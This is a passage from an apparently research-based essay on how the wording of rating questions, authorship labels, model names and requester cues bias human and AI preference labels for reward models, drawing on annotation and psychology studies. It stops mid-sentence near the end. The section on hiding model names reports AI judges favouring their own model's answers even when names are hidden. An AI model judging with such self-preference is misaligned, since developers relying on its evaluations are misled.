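Christian and colleagues suspect that asking raters for the better response makes reward models less sensitive to bad content. They had ten open-source reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and each model had a vocabulary of roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. The researchers repeated the test with "best" and then "worst" in place of "greatest", and compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative each word is.

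When the question asked for the best thing, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the models on average distinguished more sharply among negative words, but only five of the ten did so individually.

The scores for "best" and "worst" weren't opposites either. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, while "depends", "impossible" and "sonder" scored well on both. "Sonder" is an invented word for the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own.

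Christian and colleagues compare this with Shafir's vacation problem, in which people pay more attention to merits when asked to choose and to faults when asked to cancel. They suggest that because raters normally say which response is better, reward models may learn to distinguish finely among good responses but not among bad ones. That would be a problem for developers who use reward models to steer a system away from harmful answers.

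This is a hypothesis, because the researchers changed the question put to the models, not the question that raters had answered. A simpler explanation may be that the models make finer distinctions among suitable answers, which are positive words for "best" and negative words for "worst". That would fit the scores, which were bunched near the bottom for most tokens and spread out at the top for a few. The vacation problem is also weak support for the hypothesis, since it didn't replicate in 2021.

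The format of the labels also cannot produce the effect by itself, because "A is better" and "B is worse" are stored as the same record, with A chosen and B rejected, and add the same penalty in training. The wording can affect a reward model only if it leads raters to pick different responses. A model might also be insensitive to differences among bad responses because its training data contained few pairs of bad responses.

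### Testing the question on raters

In the closest experiment with annotators, Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference between asking whether an item complied with a rule and asking whether it violated the rule. But those annotators judged one item at a time and didn't compare responses.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined whether language models' choices fit a single set of dollar values. The results depended on the question design and the model, and in some cases two kinds of question gave values with opposite signs. The study recommends checking a model's judgments against people's where possible. It notes that people are inconsistent too, so the useful comparison is whether the model is more inconsistent than the people it replaces. The study didn't compare asking models to choose an option with asking them to reject one, so it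 doesn't show whether that change would matter.

A direct test would show raters the same pairs of responses and randomly ask half of them which is better and the other half which is worse. The paired design that Ghafouri and colleagues propose for checking reworded questions would suit this, since each rater would see only one version. The test would need a few precautions:

- Other people should first identify the response with more merits and faults. If A's total is 110%, B's must be 90%, so averaging over all responses always gives 100% and hides the effect.
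- The order of the responses should vary, so that a habit of picking the first one doesn't look like a framing effect.
- Some of the rich responses should be unpopular, because those are the ones that separate compatibility from accentuation.
- A few pairs should have an obvious answer, to show how many raters misread "worse".

With 200 independent answers to each question, the margin of error for a total would be about 10 percentage points. The test would need more answers if each rater judged many pairs. To test the hypothesis about reward models directly, researchers could then train one reward model on each set of labels and compare how well the two models rank bad responses.

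### Asking for both the best and the worst

Requesters can ask both questions. In *best–worst scaling*, annotators see several items at once, usually four, and pick the one with the most of some property and the one with the least. If an annotator sees items A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst, the two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons. A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D, which leaves only the order of B and C unknown.

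Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021), in *Ruddit*, used this method to measure how offensive 6,000 Reddit comments were. Each comment appeared in eight different sets of four, and six people judged each set, giving 48 judgments per comment. The score is a simple subtraction:

score = share of times picked as most offensive − share of times picked as least offensive

A comment picked as most offensive in 12 of its 48 judgments and least offensive in 6 would score 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125 on a scale from −1 to 1. To check reliability, the researchers repeatedly split the judgments for each set into random halves and calculated scores from each half. Scores from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.88, so similar annotators would probably produce similar scores.

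The method could be useful for comparing AI responses because raters have to consider both what makes a response good and what makes it bad. It needs at least three responses, though, because with only two, picking the best also identifies the worst.

The usual score can also hide the responses that matter most here. A rich but flawed response that 40% of raters pick as best and 40% pick as worst scores 0, the same as a bland response that nobody picks as either. Keeping the two shares separate would let a developer tell these responses apart and examine the first one more closely.

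The question about the low end of a scale needs as much care as the one about the high end. Hada and colleagues explained "least offensive" to annotators as "most supportive", but a comment about train times is neither offensive nor supportive. An annotator who followed the explanation would pick a warm compliment as less offensive than the comment about train times, while one who thought only about offense might see no difference between them. The low end of the scale therefore partly measures kindness. Asking for the "best" and "worst" responses could likewise measure two different qualities if raters took "best" to mean the most useful and "worst" to mean the most dangerous.

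## Telling raters who or what wrote the response

Telling raters who or what wrote each response can shift their labels, even when the guideline and rating question stay the same. *Attribution bias* means judging the same text differently depending on who or what supposedly wrote it. Most experiments on it compare AI writing with human writing, although RLHF raters usually compare two AI responses.

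### Why researchers swap the labels

Suppose raters see an AI answer and a human answer, each labeled with its true author, and 40% pick the AI answer. The human answer may be better, or raters may dislike anything labeled as AI. Showing the same answers without labels to another group helps separate these explanations. If half of that group picks the AI answer, the labels must have made a difference.

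It's still unclear whether the AI label prejudiced people or prompted them to look for faults that AI answers really have, such as invented facts. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) compared only two groups, people who knew the source of each answer and people who didn't. For popular questions, people tended to prefer AI answers, but significantly less so when they knew the source, which either explanation could account for.

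A group with swapped labels can separate them. People who go by the label will now favor the AI answer, because it carries the human label. People who have noticed real faults in it will still reject it. If the label adds or subtracts about the same amount either way,

effect of the text = average of the true-label and swapped-label results

effect of the label = half the difference between them

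If 40% of raters pick the AI answer when the labels are true and 60% pick it when the labels are swapped, the average is 50%. This means the answers are equally good, and the labels shift the result by 10 points in either direction. Researchers often report the full 20-point difference, which is the effect of moving the human label from one answer to the other.

### Experiments with all three groups

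In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one story in 99 styles. Then 556 people each compared five pairs of passages and picked the one in each pair that better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, gave Mechanical Turk workers three tasks. In one, workers judged whether the opening of a Wikipedia article or an AI rephrasing of it was more readable. In the other two, they judged which news summary was clearer and more relevant, and which of two paragraphs better supported an argument.

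The table shows how often evaluators picked the AI text.

| Task | Evaluators | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary style | People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Literary style | AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| Rephrasing | People | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| Summaries | People | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
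| Persuasion | People | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |

In the literary study, the rate at which people chose the AI passages averaged 54.7% across true and swapped labels, almost the same as the 55.3% without labels. The labels therefore pushed choices about equally in both directions. In Bradley–Terry terms, the AI passages had a score gap of −0.09 with true labels and 0.47 with swapped ones, so swapping the labels alone reversed which author came out ahead.

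The result is probably not due to chance. Each person answered only five times, so even a correlation of 0.2 among each person's answers would leave the 13.7-point difference more than four standard errors from zero. But the human label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", and some people may have deferred to a published author rather than to humans in general. Haverals and Martin tested plainer labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and got similar results, but only with the AI models.

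Those models sometimes overlooked plain evidence. One exercise banned the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. The AI evaluators picked that attempt 28.9% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 63.9% when it was labeled as human-written. One evaluation described it as "effectively omitting" the letter. People picked it less often when it was labeled as human-written (18.2%, down from 38.7% with the correct label), but each group had just over 30 people, so the difference could be chance.

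In Zhu and colleagues' study, the group without labels was not entirely blind, because workers first had to guess which text a human had written. This made them think about authorship before they chose. They guessed no better than chance on rephrasings, but their guesses were related to their preferences. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between true and swapped labels.

### Small effects and null results

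In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable effect of the author label on ratings in a preregistered experiment. Each of 254 people read one story of about 200 words, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The story was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or to Claude, or had no author line. Average ratings out of 7 were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no author line.

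With groups this small, the margin of error for the 0.20-point gap between the human and AI labels is about 0.44 points. The true effect of the AI label could be anywhere from a penalty of more than half a point to a slight advantage. The experiment could reliably detect medium effects but not small ones.

*Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), a larger study, found small effects for poems. The researchers showed 1,342 people a ChatGPT poem and attributed it to either ChatGPT or "a poet". The AI label lowered ratings by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations, mostly for poems in the first person. The gap in the short-fiction study works out at a similar 0.14 standard deviations. However, Raj and colleagues found no significant effect for stories among 1,383 people.

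The same researchers later ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. People rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a news article from Michigan Ross, Berg's business school.

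Changing the question didn't remove the penalty for text labeled as AI-written. In an experiment described in the paper's *Online Appendix*, some people judged a text's artistry and others judged its objective quality and coherence. The AI label lowered ratings in both groups, by amounts that didn't differ significantly. It also lowered ratings of prize-winning stories by human writers, so poor AI writing can't explain the penalty.

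### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different units. Suppose an AI label lowers a text's rating by 0.16 standard deviations. If people's ratings of two equally good texts vary independently, about 45.5% of people would pick the text with the AI label, and swapping the labels would move choices by 9 points. If half of the variation in ratings comes from some people being more generous than others, swapping the labels would move choices by about 13 points, because differences in generosity cancel out when each person compares both texts. That is close to the 13.7 points in the literary study, although the conversion is rough.

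The Mechanical Turk results, at 32 to 37 points, are still much larger. Workers there saw "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" side by side, which draws attention to the contrast and gives them an easy way to choose between similar texts. People in the literary study also decided faster with labels, taking about 90 seconds instead of 116. Someone who rates a single story may barely notice who wrote it. In the short-fiction experiment, the researchers excluded the 14% of participants who couldn't identify the author label afterward.

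Results on persuasive writing suggest that a study's design may matter more than its subject. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message about public policy, attributed to an AI model, a human expert or nobody. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their views or how accurate they found the message. Zhu and colleagues found a 32-point difference when workers compared two persuasive paragraphs. The outcomes also differed, because these workers judged which paragraph better supported an argument, not whether it changed their minds.

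Evidence from translation also suggests that labels have larger effects when people see both. In *Human or machine?*, people rated texts with an AI label at 12.35 out of 15 on average and texts with a human label at 13.67, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations. Each person rated texts with both labels, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

Attitudes toward AI may also have changed over time, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show a trend. The penalty persisted throughout the 16 experiments, which ran from March 2023 to June 2024. An average effect near zero can also hide differences between people with different attitudes. In the short-fiction study, people with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried the AI label, while people with a high opinion of AI were not.

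### Hiding model names

Brand names could affect ratings in the same way. On Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, users see responses from two anonymous models and learn the models' names only after voting. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), the site hides the names to get unbiased feedback and to make the rankings harder to manipulate. A user who could see the names could vote for a favorite company without reading the responses. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site also discards votes when a model reveals its identity.

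Data-labeling companies use similar precautions. When Surge AI compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, its evaluators saw only "Model A" and "Model B", and the company randomized which was which for each conversation. Some studies show the names on purpose. *Human-AI Interaction* (2026) had 24 students compare answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the names visible, to reflect how students choose AI tools. Without a blind group, such a study can't measure how much the names affected the students' preferences.

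*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment with people. In it, 162 people completed three tasks with one of six GPT or Claude models, after reading a page that described either that model or another from the same family. Someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. Before starting, people rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 when it had been oversold, against 4.79 when it had been undersold. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close, even though the undersold group used stronger models on average. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, not the one described.

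The page also showed scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of model names. Morabito and colleagues argue that the preference data behind public leaderboards reflect users' expectations at least as much as the models' abilities. That claim is too strong for sites that hide names until after the vote, because their users don't know which model's reputation to apply.

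Most experiments that swap model names use AI judges instead of people. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for text labeled as Claude's rose from 11.32% to 51.35%. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used no brand names in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models rated sets of story ideas labeled "your own selection" or "another language model". Average scores out of 7 were about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of which model had made the selection.

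*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested placebo labels by putting different labels on two responses from the same model. Most of the AI judges still shifted toward the response that the labels favored.

Hiding names doesn't remove every clue to who wrote a response. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges each ranked medical answers, including one from their own model. Without names, they favored their own model by 1.24 places. Showing the names reduced this by only 0.09 places, so the judges must have been responding to something in the answers, perhaps a familiar style. Human raters who use one chatbot every day may also recognize its style.

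### Is authorship irrelevant?

Whether an authorship effect is a bias depends on the property being rated. Zhu and colleagues asked which paragraph was more readable. Changing the authorship label doesn't change how readable a paragraph is, or whether it avoids the letter "e", so any effect of the label on ratings of properties like these is an error.

But readers can reasonably care who wrote something. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people in Japan rate the author of a text before and after learning how much of it AI had supposedly written or edited. Opinions of the author generally fell, especially for social and personal writing, which included letters of thanks and encouragement. Readers mentioned a loss of sincerity and effort. A thank-you letter is partly evidence that someone took the trouble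 to write it, so learning that AI wrote it changes what the letter means. (Asking people to rate the same author again also invites them to change their answers.)

Effort also seems to matter in fiction. Readers in the short-fiction study estimated that the story took 148 minutes to write when they were told a human wrote it, and 6 minutes when they were told an AI did. Those who thought it took longer also enjoyed it more, though this is only a correlation. Someone who values fiction as another person's work isn't misreading it, so if the rating question asks how much people enjoy or value a story, the label may change the correct answer.

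Authorship can also be evidence of quality. A rater who can't check an answer about tax law has good reason to trust an accountant more than an anonymous stranger. But a developer comparing two sources already knows their reputations, so if raters rely on them, the labels add little information about the answers.

### When both responses come from AI

Most of these reasons for valuing human authorship do not apply when both responses come from AI, because neither took human effort and neither can be more sincere for having a human author. If the AI label lowers both scores by the same amount, the predicted choice stays the same, because it depends only on the gap between the scores.

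But the label might not lower both scores equally. Suppose a user writes that their father has died. Response A says, "I remember how I felt when I lost my own father," and response B offers sympathy and suggests whom to call first. Raters who think a person wrote A may find it comforting, while those who know an AI wrote it will see that the memory is invented. If users will know they are talking to an AI, raters should know it too, because they are judging how the response will work for those users.

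Model and company names are different, because they can favor one response over the other. They also make evaluation circular, since a model with a good reputation gets more votes, which improve its reputation. A requester who wants to compare responses should therefore say that both come from AI but hide which model wrote which. (Telling raters that their answers will *train* an AI is a separate disclosure, with its own possible effects.)

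Raters can still guess who or what wrote a response when names are hidden. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) points out that experiments with labels don't show what people believe about a work's origin when nobody tells them. Requesters can ask raters whether they recognized either model, but only after the raters have chosen, so that the question doesn't make them think about authorship beforehand. If raters who recognized a model chose it much more often than other raters did, its reputation may have influenced them, or they may like its style.

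## What paid annotators think the requester wants

Raters who don't know which model wrote a response may still guess which response the requester hopes they will pick. They can find clues in the guideline, the examples, the practice items and the name of the company. Psychologists call such clues *demand characteristics*. Orne (1962) defined them in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* as all the cues that convey the experimenter's hypothesis to a participant, including rumors about the study and the procedure itself. For instance, someone who takes the same test before and after a treatment will realize that the researcher expects a change.

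Orne argued that volunteers want to be "good subjects" who produce useful results, so they try, often without realizing it, to work out the hypothesis and confirm it. In one trial, each person got about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. They were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Other people continued for hours even though a card told them to tear up every sheet they finished, because they assumed it was a test of endurance. These informal trials had three or four people per group, and they show obedience rather than distorted answers.

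In another, more relevant experiment by Orne, participants in two groups each spent four hours alone in the same comfortable, well-lit room. One group signed alarming release forms and had a red panic button, as in studies of sensory deprivation, while the other was told it was only a control group. The groups differed in the direction the researchers had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, although neither group had undergone sensory deprivation. Only six of the differences were significant, even at a lenient 10% level.

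### When pleasing the requester is part of the job

An annotator's job is to try to give requesters the labels they want, whereas a volunteer who tries to confirm the hypothesis spoils the experiment. Annotators also have more to lose than volunteers, because a requester on Mechanical Turk can reject a worker's submission, and the worker then loses the payment and gets a lower approval rate. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, mention both risks as reasons why workers pay attention to what researchers expect.

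Many requesters accept only workers with a high approval rate. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) required a rate above 95% and more than 500 completed tasks, which the researchers call fairly standard. If a worker has 480 approvals out of 500 tasks, six rejections in a row would lower their rate from 96% to 94.9% and shut them out of every task with that cutoff.

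Requesters also mix in check questions, for which they have already decided the correct answer. Checks with obvious answers catch careless raters, but checks that require judgment give raters a reason to answer as the requester would. Suppose a rater prefers response A but thinks there is a 70% chance that the requester prefers B. If the pair is a check question, picking A will count as a mistake 70% of the time and picking B only 30%. If it's an ordinary pair, picking B carries no penalty. A rater who can't tell which pairs are checks, and who cares only about getting paid, should always pick B.

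In the shopping task described earlier, it is hard to tell whether the workers whose threshold shifted with the practice items came to understand the task differently or learned which answer the requester usually wanted.

Money doesn't always make much difference, though. In the wheelchair-access experiment, a bonus for accuracy raised agreement with the answer key by only about 2 points.

### One label, three possible reasons

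The dataset records the same label when raters pick the shorter of two responses for different reasons. One rater may be following a guideline that asks for concise answers. Another may have a guideline that doesn't mention length, but have noticed that short responses tended to win in the practice items. A third may be tired of long-winded chatbots and want the next one to be briefer.

If the guideline asked for concise answers, the label reflects what the requester asked for, even if the rater disagrees with the rule. People trained to use partial return in the grid game often disagreed with the rule they were taught.

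When annotators guess what the requester wants without being told, the guess can help or do harm. Workers who learned that a robot dog didn't count as a dog went on to reject stuffed toys, as the requester wanted. But a rater may also guess that the company hopes its new model will beat the old one, and favor whichever response seems newer. De Quidt and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes want their measurements to include people's responses to perceived pressure from an authority, such as an employer. Similarly, a correct guess about what a system's designers want is good work if annotators are only standing in for the designers, but a bias if they are supposed to provide evidence of what users like.

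In *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, Corneille and Lush (2022) distinguish between participants' awareness of a hypothesis, their motivation to comply with it, and their strategy for complying. A rater can know what the requester wants without trying to provide it, or can try to provide it but guess wrong. They also stress that demand characteristics can produce genuine experiences. A rater who expects the requester to favor a response may come to find it better, and would then honestly deny trying to please anyone.

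### Telling people which result the researchers want

To measure how far people go along with a researcher's wishes, De Quidt and colleagues stated those wishes openly. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 tasks, most of them games played for small sums. With a *weak* signal, they told participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to do more, or less, of something than they normally would. With a *strong* signal, they asked participants to do more, or less, than they normally would, using the words "You will do us a favor if you..."

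In one task, the dictator game, people decided how much of $1 to give to another participant. The table shows the average gift.

| | Signal to give less | No signal | Signal to give more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | 31.8 cents | 31.3 cents | 38.2 cents |
| Strong signal | 25.1 cents | 28.2 cents | 43.4 cents |

The researchers wanted to know how much people would give if they had no wish to please anyone. The group without a signal can't answer that, because its members may have guessed that the researchers hoped for generosity, or for selfishness. But if an open signal has more influence than any such guess, the answer must lie between the averages for the two opposite signals. The strong signals put it between 25.1 and 43.4 cents, and the weak ones between 31.8 and 38.2. (In the weak experiment, the average without a signal fell just below this range, but the difference is small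 enough to be chance.)

The same method can check whether an effect of new wording is real. Suppose a requester tests an old and a new guideline, and within each group tells some raters that it expects more picks for response A and others that it expects fewer. The smallest and largest effects consistent with the results are

smallest effect = new guideline, signal for fewer − old guideline, signal for more

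largest effect = new guideline, signal for more − old guideline, signal for fewer

If the share picking A ranges from 48% to 53% under the old guideline and from 57% to 62% under the new one, the effect is between 4 points (57 − 53) and 14 points (62 − 48). The lower figure is above zero, so a wish to please can't explain the whole effect. De Quidt and colleagues applied this method to a task in which people pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes. Paying by results raised the average score by 541 points. They estimated the true effect at between 530 and 588 points using the weak signals, and between 177 and 949 using the strong ones.

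Across all 11 tasks, opposite weak signals moved average behavior apart by 0.13 standard deviations, and the effect wasn't significant in most tasks. Opposite strong signals moved it apart by about 0.6 standard deviations. For preference labels on a pair that splits raters evenly, these shifts would be roughly 6.5 and 30 percentage points. With the larger shift, 65% would pick A under one signal and 35% under the other, and the score gap would move from 0.62 to −0.62.

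Both kinds of signal had similar effects on what people believed the researchers wanted. The strong signals may have worked better because they asked for a favor, or because they made people more certain of that belief. A question with only two answers couldn't detect a change in certainty.

One of the method's two assumptions is that people move toward what the researcher wants rather than away from it. Orne suspected that very obvious cues make people lean the other way because they are trying to be honest, but this seems rare in these games. When people played twice, with a strong signal the second time, about 65% complied, 30% didn't change their answer and 5% did the opposite.

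The other assumption, that the open signal is stronger than the hidden cues, is more doubtful in paid annotation. Participants in the dictator game did not risk having their work rejected if they gave 30 cents. For a rater who could lose access to a project, a series of check questions that all favor cautious responses may be a stronger cue than a sentence about what the requester expects.

### Revealing the hypothesis

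Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, people chose between news stories from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Some read that the researchers expected people to favor outlets friendly to their own party, and others read the opposite. Neither message moved the results closer to the stated hypothesis, and the same was true of the other experiments.

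The researchers also offered some people an extra $0.25 if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, this increased the measured effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment on whether people are less willing to attack a country described as a democracy. In an experiment on welfare, the increase was 5 points and only borderline significant. The offer had no detectable effect on people recruited through Qualtrics, a survey company, who also seemed to pay less attention. Many participants never took in the hypothesis. In the first two surveys, telling people the hypothesis raised the share who could later pick it from a list by only 10 to 22 points.

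These results can be consistent with the large effects of strong signals in the games, because De Quidt and colleagues measured average answers, while Mummolo and Peterson measured the difference between two groups. A cue that raises both groups' answers by 5 points changes the averages but not the difference. Mummolo and Peterson also only stated an expectation, without asking for a favor, and weak signals of that kind had little effect in the games either.

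It was also usually harder to help the researcher in the political experiments. When researchers ask participants to give more money, the participants know what to do, but those who read about a single country have to realize that the description will differ for other people, then work out which way to adjust their own answer. This difficulty can't explain the news experiment, though, because people saw both stories and could easily have picked the one that fit the hypothesis.

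Later studies mostly find that the effects are small. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tried to erase or reverse known results, as dishonest researchers might, by using strong signals in opposite directions, but never succeeded. Undergraduates offered $1.87 on average for a lottery ticket worth $1, and those who had read that offering less would be a favor still offered $1.74. The signals did create false effects in the larger online samples when the true difference was close to zero. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of their 2,254 participants the hypothesis, which changed what people believed about the study but not how they behaved. A review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson,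 2026), also concludes that the impact is probably limited.

This is only partly reassuring for annotation. A rater sees both responses side by side, so anyone who thinks the requester likes short answers knows which one to pick. Raters also work for the same requester repeatedly, and their income may depend on matching the requester's answers. The $0.25 bonus on Mechanical Turk comes closest to that situation, and it was the only condition in which Mummolo and Peterson found that people could be swayed.

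### Training an AI to be fair

Some annotators may care less about the requester than about the AI they are helping to train. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) studied this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting an unfair offer means giving up money. Participants responded to offers from other people or from an AI, and some were told that their choices would train an AI to make offers.

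*Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each and payouts ranging from $1 to $6. People who thought they were training an AI insisted on fairer splits, whether or not they stood to benefit. An earlier paper by the same team, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), found this even among people who would never encounter the AI.

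Participants could later play again, knowing that their answers wouldn't train anything. Those who had trained an AI before still behaved differently, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to shape the AI. Treiman and colleagues think a habit had formed. Demand characteristics are another possibility. The mention of training may have suggested that the researchers were interested in fairness, and participants could have carried that idea into the second session. The researchers didn't ask about motives, and Kool told WashU that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences.

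In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), participants trained an AI to *respond* to offers. Some would make offers to that AI themselves in a later session. They would have kept more of the money if the AI had learned to accept low offers, so a selfish participant who planned ahead should have accepted unfair offers during training. Participants rejected them instead, which the researchers take as a sign of intuition rather than calculation. The result is evidence against self-interest, but someone who had thought carefully and wanted the AI to refuse unfair offers would have made the same choices.

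How much people know about the training also matters. In *Opting In?* (2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most didn't read how this would work. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. Participants chose whether to read, so the readers may have been different to begin with.

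A rater might likewise enjoy a flattering response but reject it because they don't think an AI should flatter people. That judgment doesn't answer the question if the developer asked which response the rater would rather receive, as OpenAI did for borderline cases. But it is what a developer needs if it wants the public to help decide how AI should behave.

### Looking for it in preference labels

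These games and surveys show what people do when they know a researcher's wishes, but not how often raters try to please a requester when they compare AI responses. The grid-game study comes closer because it collected preferences. When it displayed each path's score, people's choices followed the score more closely, although nobody had told them to use it. They may have found the score useful or assumed that the researchers showed it because they wanted people to follow it.

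A direct test could use pairs of responses in which one is shorter and neither is clearly better, with a guideline that doesn't mention length. The requester would then change one thing at a time for a random half of the raters.

| Change | What a shift in the labels would suggest |
|---|---|
| Say that the requester expects raters to favor the shorter response | Raters adjust their answers to please the requester |
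| Make payment depend on matching hidden answers, instead of guaranteeing it | Raters answer for the money, if labels move toward what they think the requester wants |
| Say that the labels will train an AI, instead of only describing what people like | Raters try to shape the AI |

None of these comparisons is perfect. Raters might treat the statement about shorter responses as a new instruction, and payment by results might make them more careful as well as more eager to please. The test would also need about 930 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 6.5 points, equivalent to the effect of the weak signals in the games.

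To interpret the payment test, the requester has to know what raters think it wants. Orne proposed showing the whole procedure to people from the same pool, without letting them take part, and asking what they think the researcher hopes to find. For preference labels, these people would read the guideline and the pairs, then say which response in each pair the requester probably favors. They haven't labeled the pairs, so they can't be inferring this from their own labels. The useful pairs are those where their guesses differ from the choices of raters with guaranteed pay. On the other pairs, a rater who wants to please the requester would pick the same response as one who doesn't.

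Asking raters directly is less reliable. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" in which participants hide what they have guessed about the study so that the researcher won't discard their results, and the researcher is happy not to find out. Annotators also worry that they could lose work by answering honestly. Someone with no say over their pay should therefore ask the questions, starting with an open one about what the project is for before mentioning any particular response.

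## Relevance instructions for search engine assessors

People who judge search results have to guess what the person who typed the query wanted, as well as what the requester wants. Search researchers have studied how instructions affect these judgments since the 1960s. They also routinely check whether different labels would change which system they judge best, a check that most annotation studies omit.

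### How a test collection works

Researchers compare search systems using a *test collection*, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and relevance judgments of how well each judged document fits a query. Every system runs the same queries, and a formula turns the judgments of its results into a score. If seven of a system's top ten results are relevant, its *precision* at ten is 0.7. *Recall* is the share of all known relevant documents that the system found.

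Other measures depend on the order of the results. *Reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, so a system whose first relevant result comes fourth scores 0.25. nDCG gives each result more credit for a higher relevance grade and an earlier position, then divides the total by the total for a perfect ordering. Researchers average the scores over all queries and rank the systems by those averages.

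Nobody can judge millions of documents for every query, so assessors usually judge only those that several search systems ranked near the top, and researchers count the rest as irrelevant.

Many of the best-known collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government evaluation program that began in 1992. TREC traditionally tells assessors to imagine that they are writing a report on the topic. A document is relevant if it contains any information they would use in the report, even if that information is only a small part of the document. Assessors also get more than the query, because a TREC topic has a title, a description of what the searcher has in mind, and a narrative that often defines which documents count as relevant (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026, *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*). Many newer collections take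 their queries from search logs and have no description or narrative.

### On the topic or useful

A document can be about the right subject without helping the searcher. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with alcohol may get a pharmacology paper they can't follow, or a tenth page that repeats the first nine. Both are *topically relevant* and would pass TREC's test. In *User Perspectives on Relevance Criteria*, Maglaughlin and Sonnenwald asked people to judge 20 documents for their own information needs and explain their decisions, and counted 29 different criteria.

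Cuadra and Katter (1967), in *Opening the Black Box of 'Relevance'*, found that relevance judgments changed with the instructions and with the use judges had in mind for the documents. They called a judge's unstated assumption about that use an "implicit use orientation". For example, a judge who imagines a student compiling a bibliography may accept anything on the subject, but may reject most of it when imagining an engineer with a problem to fix. Cuadra and Katter warned that relevance judgments, as researchers usually collected them, might be unreliable and sensitive to uncontrolled conditions. They also hoped to learn when one person can accurately adopt another's purpose, as an assessor must.

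More recent assessors still infer the searcher's purpose themselves. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight search researchers judge documents from a 2019 TREC collection that has no narratives and write down what they thought each searcher wanted. For a query about types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, in cerebral palsy, one assessor imagined a patient's sibling who was worried about the future. Another imagined someone with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the two conditions, and this assessor rejected nearly every document. Chance-corrected agreement on that query was 0.06.

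### Five pages of guidelines for legal documents

If assessors disagree because the instructions leave too much open, longer instructions should help. Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012) tested this in *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, using documents from a TREC exercise on lawsuits. In these lawsuits, one side has to hand over every relevant document. A senior lawyer decides what is relevant and other reviewers apply that decision, so a reviewer who disagrees with the lawyer is wrong.

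Two assessors judged some documents using a short topic statement, which covered any plan or effort to alter, destroy or keep documents or evidence. They judged others using five pages of guidelines, which the senior lawyer had written after dozens of hours of discussing the topic with the participating teams. The guidelines included sample sentences from relevant documents. There were roughly 234 documents for each set of instructions, about half of them relevant. The table shows kappa values from *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?* (Webber, 2012), a talk on the experiment.

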